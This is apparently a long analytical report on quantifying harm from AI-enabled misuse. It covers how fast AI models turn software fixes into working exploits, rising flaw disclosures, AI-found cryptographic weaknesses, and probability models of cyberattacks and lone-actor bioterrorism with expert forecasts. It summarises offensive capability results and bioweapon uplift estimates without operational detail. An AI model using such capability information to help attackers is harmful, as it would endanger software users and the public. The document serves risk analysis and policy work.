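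A few very early attacks can make the average negative even when defenders usually have time to act. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is −7 days. The fall since 2018 therefore reflects both how often attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about and how fast they react to fixes. AI was probably not the main cause of the fall. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Attackers were already getting faster, so part of any further speed-up in 2026 is a continuation of that trend.

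The Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the time between the release of a fix and a working exploit. Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the Firefox browser. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours.

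For these fixes, the median delay between Mozilla publishing the corrected code and releasing the corrected browser was 19 days. If attackers take a month to build an exploit from the published code, users who update promptly are protected about 11 days before it is ready, but if attackers take a day, those users are exposed for about 18 days. Building the exploit 29 days sooner therefore adds 18 days of exposure, because users are still protected in time if the exploit is ready up to 11 days sooner.

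In some ways, the test makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. Mythos Preview attacked the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, in isolation from the rest of the browser, and the times are the fastest of three attempts. The model failed to exploit ten of the 18 flaws. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But Firefox updates itself and is close to the best case for defenders. On Windows, where the model had no source code to read, it gained full control through eight of 21 flaws at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of enrolled devices.

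Real attackers can be nearly as fast. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service companies use to develop software, one day after the flaw was disclosed. *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave government agencies three days to install the fix. That is a very short deadline for a large organisation, but an agency that met it could still have been open to attack for several days.

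Attackers may be able to find a flaw without a fix to study. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix was available, starting from a rough idea of what it concerned. Developers of open-source software often share news of a flaw privately with the people who need to prepare for it. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, telling more people gives defenders more help but also increases the danger of a leak.

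### How quickly defenders install the fix

Defenders were getting slower even before the AI models of 2026. In a study of more than 13,000 organisations, the telecoms company Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

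The 43 days presumably describe only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If nearly three quarters of a set of flaws are still open, the median time to fix the whole set is not 43 days, because more than half of the set has no end date yet. The times for the open flaws are censored, a problem that also complicates uplift trials. Organisations may never fix many of these flaws, which would then have no defenders' date.

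Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they can't show any effect of the 2026 models. Organisations also had 50 per cent more critical flaws to fix than in the previous year, and the extra work alone could explain the delay.

#### The rise in reported flaws in 2026

The workload has grown much faster since then. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counts the entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws.

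| Month | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4,033 | 5,814 | 44% |
| June | 3,682 | 7,952 | 116% |
| August | 3,629 | 10,536 | 190% |

From March to August 2026, the catalogue gained about 47,200 entries, almost as many as in all of 2025. The 2025 total of 48,185 was a record, according to The Stack.

AI is the obvious explanation for the rise, but it doesn't account for all of it. In March, before Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, the count was already more than 55 per cent above the previous year. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, warned that his projection depended partly on a campaign to add older flaws to the catalogue, and those additions don't measure how quickly people find new ones. Extra spending on the search may explain some of the rest, as Epoch AI noted of the surge among Anthropic's partners.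 Even so, the number of flaws in August was nearly twice Gamblin's revised forecast of 5,499.

More reported flaws could be good or bad for defenders. Somebody can usually fix a reported flaw, and every fix leaves attackers with one flaw fewer. Epoch AI cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said that leading AI models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But attackers can also learn from each fix where to look, and somebody has to install it. Suppose an organisation can install 100 fixes a month and the number arriving rises from 100 to 150. After six months it has a backlog of 300 fixes, and if it works through them in order, a new one waits three months. The exposure window for each new flaw has therefore grown by three months, even though attackers are no faster.

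Organisations avoid some of this by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of all flaws, so this should work well when organisations can tell which ones are dangerous, but that is difficult. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 13 of them, and in one case gained full control. Ratings based on what human attackers find worthwhile may be a poor guide once the work costs a few thousand dollars.

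### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026, so many serious flaws became public that security professionals began calling the month "Black October". The two worst were in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known, and could have let an attacker take over a web server. Geller (2026) reports in *Critical PHP vulnerabilities expose vast majority of websites to potential compromise* that government agencies urged organisations to take their sites offline until they could fix the flaws.

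The public learned of the two PHP flaws on 21 October, but defenders had already been working on them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by PHP's maintainers, researchers and security companies. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently. This coalition prepared fixes and other protections before announcing anything.

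Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to develop working exploits. An attacker who started when the defenders did and worked at that speed would have been ready about six weeks before the fixes came out. OpenAI said that "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did", but Wiz's independent discovery shows that the flaws were not especially hard to rediscover by then. Defenders may have been a few weeks ahead of attackers, and a small shift in timing matters most when the gap is that narrow.

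GitLab issued fixes on 12 October and then had to issue more for a second flaw with the maximum severity score, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws from about a week, including some in Linux that somebody had accidentally posted in the wrong group chat.

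AI helped defenders find the PHP flaws first, so the PHP case is weak evidence for Lake's (2026) view, in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, that the wave of incidents is a sign that AI has given attackers an advantage. Only a day after the PHP fixes came out, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Black October* that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm. At that point, the organisations that take 43 days to install a fix had hardly begun.

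By the end of the month, the news was less reassuring. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions the strain on specialists who handle cyber incidents and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he adds that the crypto industry has a very long history of hacks. He still expected people to muddle through, at considerable expense. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether he is right, since it rises both when defenders are winning and when they are falling behind. It would be better to measure the share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploit before most users have the fix.

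### Replacing encryption in time

With encryption, defenders can lose years before the attackers' date. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once somebody learns how to break the code. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, expressed the problem as an inequality. Defenders are in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how long it will be until somebody can break it. Mosca had quantum computers in mind, which could break several widely used codes if they become powerful enough, but the inequality applies equally to a mathematical discovery.

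Suppose that medical records must stay secret for 10 years, that replacing their encryption will take 8 years, and that nobody will be able to break the old encryption for 20 years. The last records encrypted the old way, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, so they are safe with two years to spare. Now suppose that AI brings the break forward by three years, to year 17. An attacker who copied those last records can read them a year too soon. Other records encrypted after year 7 are also exposed, but for less time.

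The three-year shift matters here because the margin was only two years. If the break were 40 years away, the shift would make no difference. Speeding up the replacement from 8 years to 5 would restore the margin, but only if it happens in time, because new encryption can't protect messages an attacker has already copied.

The secrecy period matters less for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a payment. A thief gains nothing by forging the signature on yesterday's login, so for logins x is close to zero and the comparison is between y and z. A thirty-year contract is more like the medical records, because its signature must remain hard to forge for decades.

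AI can also lengthen y. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. An organisation that had planned to switch to HAWK would have to choose another scheme, though it is far better to learn this before the switch than after. The paper also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version has more rounds of scrambling, so the attack does not break AES as people use it.

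#### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

In early December 2026, the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

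The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

"No immediate threat" is a statement about z, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show whether Mosca's inequality holds. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years is harmless for a login but serious for a medical record that must stay secret for twenty. To check the inequality, outsiders would need to know which codes are affected and how long replacing them would take, which they can't work out while the findings are secret. Publishing the findings would let everyone start replacing the affected codes, but it would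 also help anyone trying to turn a weakness into a working attack.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory would find the same weakness within a year, secrecy delays attackers by at most a year. Replacing a widely used code can take much longer, so the delay helps only if the people responsible for the affected systems learn enough to start replacing the code before the delay ends.

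## Turning a time shift into expected harm when attacks are rare

In the invented case, the tool adds about 1.75 months of expected exposure. That exposure leads to harm only if someone attacks during it, so an analyst must also estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm an average attack would do.

### Rate times exposure

Let r be the attack rate, the expected number of attacks per year while attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready. If r stays constant over a window of w years, the chance of at least one attack is

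1 − e^(−rw)

For rare attacks this is very close to r × w. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, a one-year window carries a 1.98 per cent chance of an attack, and the shortcut gives 2 per cent. If a tool lengthens expected exposure by Δw years and an average attack causes damage D, then

added chance of an attack ≈ r × Δw

added expected harm ≈ r × Δw × D

Suppose the attack rate in the invented case is 2 per cent a year and an average attack costs $50 billion. The extra 1.75 months are 0.146 years, so the tool adds a 0.29 per cent chance of an attack (about 1 in 340) and about $146 million of expected harm.

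| | Without the tool | With the tool | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exposure | 5.3 months | 7.1 months | 1.75 months |
| Chance of an attack | 0.88% | 1.18% | 0.29 points |
| Expected harm | $442 million | $588 million | $146 million |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The $146 million is an average rather than a loss anyone would see. In about 997 cases out of 1,000 the tool adds no attack, and in the other three it adds one that costs $50 billion on average.

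When attacks are frequent, the expected number of attacks is a better measure than the chance of at least one. If attackers struck once a month on average, lengthening a window from one month to four would raise the chance of at least one attack from 63 to 98 per cent, while the expected number of attacks would rise from one to four. The formula for expected harm still works because it uses the expected number of attacks.

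The rate r is usually the hardest input to estimate because it describes attackers who already have the capability, so records from years when nobody had it are little help. The rate can also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more conflict that isn't between great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. If the extra exposure fell in a violent period with a 6 per cent rate, the tool would add about $440 million of expected harm instead of $146 million.

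### One-off shifts and lasting rises

A tool that brings a date forward adds exposure once, while one that makes attacks more frequent adds expected harm every year until defenders adapt. If attackers already have the capability and a tool raises their attack rate from 2 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, it adds 0.1 expected attacks and $5 billion of expected harm, 34 times as much as the one-off shift. The higher rate adds more expected harm than the one-off shift after three and a half months.

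SaferAI's cyber models estimate this second kind of effect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helped most with three of fourteen attack tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Attackers repeat such steps in every attack, so they would benefit from the help each time.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also calculate yearly harm much as SaferAI does, but they add a factor for how people access the model. This factor is 1 for a public service and lower for restricted access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights.

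With Anterola and colleagues' central inputs for cyber attacks, restrictions would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration, so the $67 billion is a worked example, not a forecast.

Many tools would cause a lasting rise in the annual rate of attacks, and when the rise starts depends on when the tool spreads. The expected damage from an earlier start is the time shift multiplied by the increase in the annual rate and by the damage per attack. If the rise from 2 to 3 per cent began three months sooner, it would add 0.25 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $125 million. Delaying the tool's release by three months could save at most the same amount, since the rise would still happen afterwards.

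### When a few attacks cause most of the harm

Insurers use a similar calculation, called a compound Poisson process, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies to AI catastrophes. Events occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. In one simple version, the losses follow an exponential curve, which makes very large losses extremely rare. If the average attack cost $50 billion, only about one in 22,000 would cost more than $500 billion.

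*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* examined attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that their severity follows a power law. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but far more common than on an exponential curve. According to the paper, models without a heavy tail would dramatically underestimate future casualties.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, 2012) reports 994 attacks over 40 years that each killed at least ten people. In a simple version of its model, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. The deadliest 1 per cent of these attacks would then account for about 27 per cent of the deaths. The same assumptions give a 32 per cent chance that at least one attack in 40 years kills 2,750 people or more, roughly the toll in New York on 11 September 2001.

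The $50 billion average in the invented case might therefore come from a mixture like this one.

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Damage | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Severe | 9% | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| Extreme | 1% | $3.2 trillion | $32 billion |

Extreme attacks are one in a hundred but account for nearly two thirds of the average harm. If they were impossible, the tool would add $53 million of expected harm instead of $146 million. If 2 per cent of attacks were extreme and 8 per cent severe, it would add $236 million. An analyst with a record of a dozen attacks could not tell which of these estimates is right, and studying typical attacks more closely would hardly help.

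The average harm from the added attacks may also differ from the average for all attacks. A tool that mainly helps less capable people might add many small attacks and very few extreme ones.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose attackers have had a capability for five years and nobody has used it. This is only weak evidence that the attack rate is very low. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, the chance of five years without an attack is 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent, and at 4 per cent a year it is still 82 per cent. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 53 per cent. It would take about 34 years without an attack to make the lower rate twice as likely as the higher.

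Years without an attack are stronger evidence against high attack rates than against low ones, but only years when attackers had the capability count. If the chance of an attack were 50 per cent a year, five years would pass without one only 3 per cent of the time, so anyone who predicted that rate should lower their estimate. By the usual 95 per cent standard, though, five years without an attack rule out only yearly chances above 45 per cent.

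Failed plots and other precursor events are more common than successful attacks, so they can provide more data. If there are 20 attempts for every successful attack, an annual attack rate of 2 per cent implies 0.4 attempts a year, and a rate of 4 per cent implies 0.8.

| What happens in five years | Chance at a 2% attack rate | Chance at a 4% attack rate | How strongly it favours the lower rate |
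|---|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | 90% | 82% | 1.1 to 1 |
| No attempt | 14% | 2% | 7.4 to 1 |
| No recorded attempt, if records include half of all attempts | 37% | 14% | 2.7 to 1 |

Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, argue that the frequency of much less severe attacks may give accurate estimates of how often the largest ones occur. This works if small and large attacks arise in much the same way. The method is less convincing for engineered epidemics, which may have little in common with bombings.

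Precursors have two other weaknesses. First, public records miss many of them. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, which implies a rate of 0.3 a year, but some experts interviewed by Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, felt strongly that the true rate of intended attacks was above ten a year. Second, a tool can change the number of attempts per success. If AI doubled each attempt's chance of success and the number of attempts stayed the same, the rate of successful attacks would double, but an analyst who watched only attempts would miss the change.

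It can also be hard to tell whether an event was a precursor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted several attempts to use its models for research that could help develop biological weapons, and it described five cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to vaccines. If each case had an independent 10 per cent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one was malicious would be 41 per cent. The true chance could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent, so these cases justify further investigation but can't yet support an estimate of the attack rate.

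### A model of epidemic terrorism by lone actors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

- A is the number of people of a given type with enough money and education to try.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
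- O is the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped.
- R is the chance per year that a person able to do all this would try.
- E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.
- D is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Righetti describes O in his tables as the share of people "caught or stopped", but the totals make sense only if O is the share who are not. He also treats O as a success rate in his survey of reviewers.

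He estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups. The "with AI" figures assume no new safeguards and two future test results. In the first, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus in a controlled trial. In the second, AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

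| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a known virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

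The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In a worse scenario, where AI or another technology also helps find new viruses, expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

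Active Site's laboratory trial found no sign of a 10-point gain on its core tasks. However, the trial was too small to rule out a gain of that size, and it tested AI from 2025.

These yearly figures describe a lasting rise. On Righetti's central numbers, the AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so bringing its arrival forward by three months would add about 3,000 in total. That assumes nothing else would have given the same help during that time.

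#### A median is not an average

Righetti ran the model many thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the medians of the results. Expected harm is the average, which is higher than the median when a distribution has a heavy upper tail. The 90 per cent range runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without AI, and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), each average is about four times its median, or about 8,000 deaths without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 difference between the medians.

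The expected death toll depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti used imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially subject experts, thought people were far less likely to cause an epidemic that large than the record of natural epidemics suggests.

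#### Where the reviewers disagreed

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates.

| Median estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without and with AI | Expected deaths per year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% and 1% | 2,000 and 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% and 0.6% | 2,000 and 8,000 |
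| The six experts alone | 0.2% and 0.6% | 5,000 and 7,000 |

The medians are close, but the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and reasoning first, which probably drew their answers towards his. Their individual answers varied much more, and in several cases two people's 90 per cent ranges did not overlap.

Some of the disagreement was about motive. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, while two argued the opposite. The reviewers also disagreed about the effect of AI. One did not expect it to solve a lone actor's technical problems, another thought the cost of equipment would still limit the increase, and a third expected a stronger effect than most people do. Several reviewers would not assume that easier attacks would tempt more people to try.

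That last point matters because ability and willingness multiply, and a laboratory trial can measure only the change in ability. In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000.

### Objections to the calculation

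Critics can fairly object that an analyst may invent a small probability and then multiply it as if it were data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was still too limited. Righetti acknowledges that it is hard to tell a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance from a 1-in-10,000 one, and that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models.

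A company that releases a tool because the risk seems "negligible", without giving a number, has still guessed a probability, and nobody can check the guess. Splitting a numerical estimate into parts at least shows which parts have evidence behind them. Righetti thinks the evidence is strongest for the number of capable people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would try and whether their virus would spread.

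Analysts can also make predictions that events could prove wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine about how such an attack may happen. This only partly answers the objection, because the predictions may go untested for years. The objection still counts against any conclusion that would change if the attack rate were ten times higher or lower.

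Another problem with relying on expected cost is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 quintillion has an expected cost of $1 billion, and anyone can raise that figure by assuming a larger loss.

But real damage has limits, and $1 quintillion is thousands of years of the world's economic output. Somebody could also invent an equally small chance that banning the tool causes the disaster, perhaps by delaying a vaccine, and the two would cancel out. The 0.29 per cent in the invented case, by contrast, is a modest probability of a loss that the world could plausibly suffer. Even so, nearly two thirds of the $146 million comes from extreme attacks whose frequency is a guess, so an analyst should also report the $53 million that remains without them. If a decision is justified only under the larger figure, the objection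 is a serious one.

The third criticism, which is specific to timing, is that a tool may bring an attack forward without adding an extra one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a determined group will attack exactly once, and otherwise it never will. If it attacks, it will do so as soon as it can, and no defence could ever stop it. If a tool moves the attack from month 24 to month 21, the chance of an attack is still 10 per cent. The harm would come three months sooner, which matters, but much less than an additional attack would. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, suffering a $50 billion loss three months early costs about $370 million, or $37 million after allowing for the 10 per cent chance.

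The invented case differs because defenders eventually become ready. The tool adds any attack that happens in the extra exposure time, because their defences would have stopped it later. Even without such defences, an earlier date gives police less time to catch the group. If they had a 3 per cent chance of catching it each month, a group that had to wait until month 24 instead of striking in month 21 would have about a 9 per cent chance of being caught in between.

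Even without the tool, some attackers would have found another target or method after the defenders were ready, so the calculation should leave out that share of the harm. If 40 per cent of the attacks in the extra exposure time would otherwise have happened later with similar damage, the tool's added harm falls from $146 million to about $88 million, plus a smaller amount for those attacks happening sooner.

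## Asking experts and forecasters for the missing numbers

The 2 per cent yearly attack rate in the invented case is an assumption. When analysts can't get such a number from records, they usually ask experts in the field or people who have forecast well in the past. The answers are opinions, and the resulting estimate depends heavily on how the analysts ask for and combine them.

### How to ask about a date

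A question about when an actor will acquire a capability should specify the actor, the task, the required reliability and the evidence that would settle the answer. Experts should give a whole probability curve over possible dates, once with the tool and once without it. Here are one hypothetical expert's answers about the criminal group.

| Chance that the group has the capability | Without the tool | With the tool | Time shift |
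|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Month 16 | Month 15 | 1 month |
| 50% | Month 24 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| 90% | Month 48 | Month 36 | 12 months |

An analyst who asked only for the 50 per cent date would miss that this expert expects the tool to save a year if the project goes badly. It also helps to ask for the chance that the group never succeeds, because this cannot be given as a date.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, collected a curve of this kind from AI experts in 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2034. These answers imply a hazard rate. If none of the three has acted by 2028, the chance that at least one does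 so by 2030 is one in three.

On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public three days earlier (Nolan, 2026). Reasonable people could disagree about whether an order that came after the release and applied only to foreign nationals restricts an "initial public release". A good question would specify in advance how to treat such cases.

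Misreading a question can do as much damage as wording it badly. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report on its AI panel after a reader showed that the institute had misinterpreted a question. The question asked panellists to predict how other people would judge an outcome, rather than how likely the outcome was.

Paired questions can also fail to isolate the effect of a single tool. Someone told to assume that AI has passed a difficult biology test will probably also assume that AI has advanced in other ways. The difference between their answer and the baseline then includes the effect of that other progress. To avoid this, the question has to hold the rest of the world fixed, for example by supposing that the developer built the tool but never let anyone use it.

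### Combining the answers

If one expert puts the yearly chance of acquisition at 50 per cent and another at 5 per cent, the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent after one year for the first and 13.5 years for the second. The average of those times is just over seven years. But if the analyst averages the two experts' probabilities for each date, the combined probability reaches 50 per cent after only 2.9 years. The second method is usually better because it gives full weight to the possibility that the first expert is right.

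When experts estimate a risk with and without a tool, comparing the two medians can mislead. Suppose three experts put the yearly risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent without the tool, and at 0.2, 3 and 1.1 per cent respectively with it. The median rises from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent, an increase of 0.8 points, yet two of the three experts think the tool adds only 0.1 points. An analyst should calculate each expert's difference first, then combine the differences.

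SaferAI did something similar in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It ran the whole risk model separately for each expert, using random draws from that expert's ranges, and then pooled the results. This avoids pairing one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's high estimate of their success rate, a combination that perhaps neither expert believes.

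More experts help less than one might expect if they have all read the same papers. When the errors of n experts have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, raises that correlation. An analyst can test for it by showing two random halves of a panel different starting figures and comparing their answers. Someone whose 90 per cent ranges contain the true value only half the time is overconfident, because the ranges are too narrow. The best evidence of overconfidence comes from questions that have since been answered, since a survey about an event that may never happen can't reveal it.

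### A forecast of AI and epidemics

In a 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do by early 2026.

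The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent as a baseline, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent, which is slightly less than double, compared with a fivefold increase among the experts.

Safeguards greatly lowered the experts' forecasts. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also kept their models closed and hard to trick, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But this estimate is for all the safeguards together, and keeping models closed depends on every capable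 developer complying.

The typical forecast of timing was more than five years too late. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

If the experts' other answers were right, an error of that size would matter a great deal. Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to 1.5 per cent, while a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent adds up to 7.3 per cent. But the yearly figure of 1.5 per cent may be too high. The participants may have expected AI not to pass the test until 2030 because they thought passing required the judgment of a working virologist. If AI could pass it so much sooner, the test may measure less of that judgment than they thought, and so passing it should raise the risk by less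 than they estimated.

### Checking forecasts against a trial

A follow-up compared predictions with an actual result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that FRI ran before Active Site's laboratory trial reported its results. FRI asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete the trial's three core tasks.

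| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The superforecasters came closest on both completion rates, and the virologists did worst. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The virologists came closest on the ratio, though. The trial was so small that its interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes every forecast in the table. It showed that the forecasters had overestimated novices, but not that they were wrong about relative uplift.

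One trial also does not show that superforecasters are generally better than experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants.

The survey also asked about the risk in 2028 of an outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The survey came after o3 had matched the virologists, so going by the earlier panel's conditional forecast, one might expect a figure nearer 1.5 per cent. The panels and definitions differed, but the comparison suggests that people asked to imagine a striking scenario may overestimate how much it would change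 their minds.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. A positive result would change their estimates more. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent.

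Parry and colleagues report that the risk estimates ended up much closer together, and interpret this as growing consensus. The convergence may partly reflect anchoring, though. Participants saw the evidence and other people's numbers at the same time, so the two influences can't be separated. The response to another question looks even more like anchoring. Half of the respondents predicted that between 6 and 7.5 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. That range is very close to the results they had just read, and in a group of 77 people, the difference between its ends is about one person.

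Forecasters in one FRI study expected AI to pass a written test far later than it did, while those in the other overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. So an analyst shouldn't correct for the first error by making every expected date earlier.

### Computer worms

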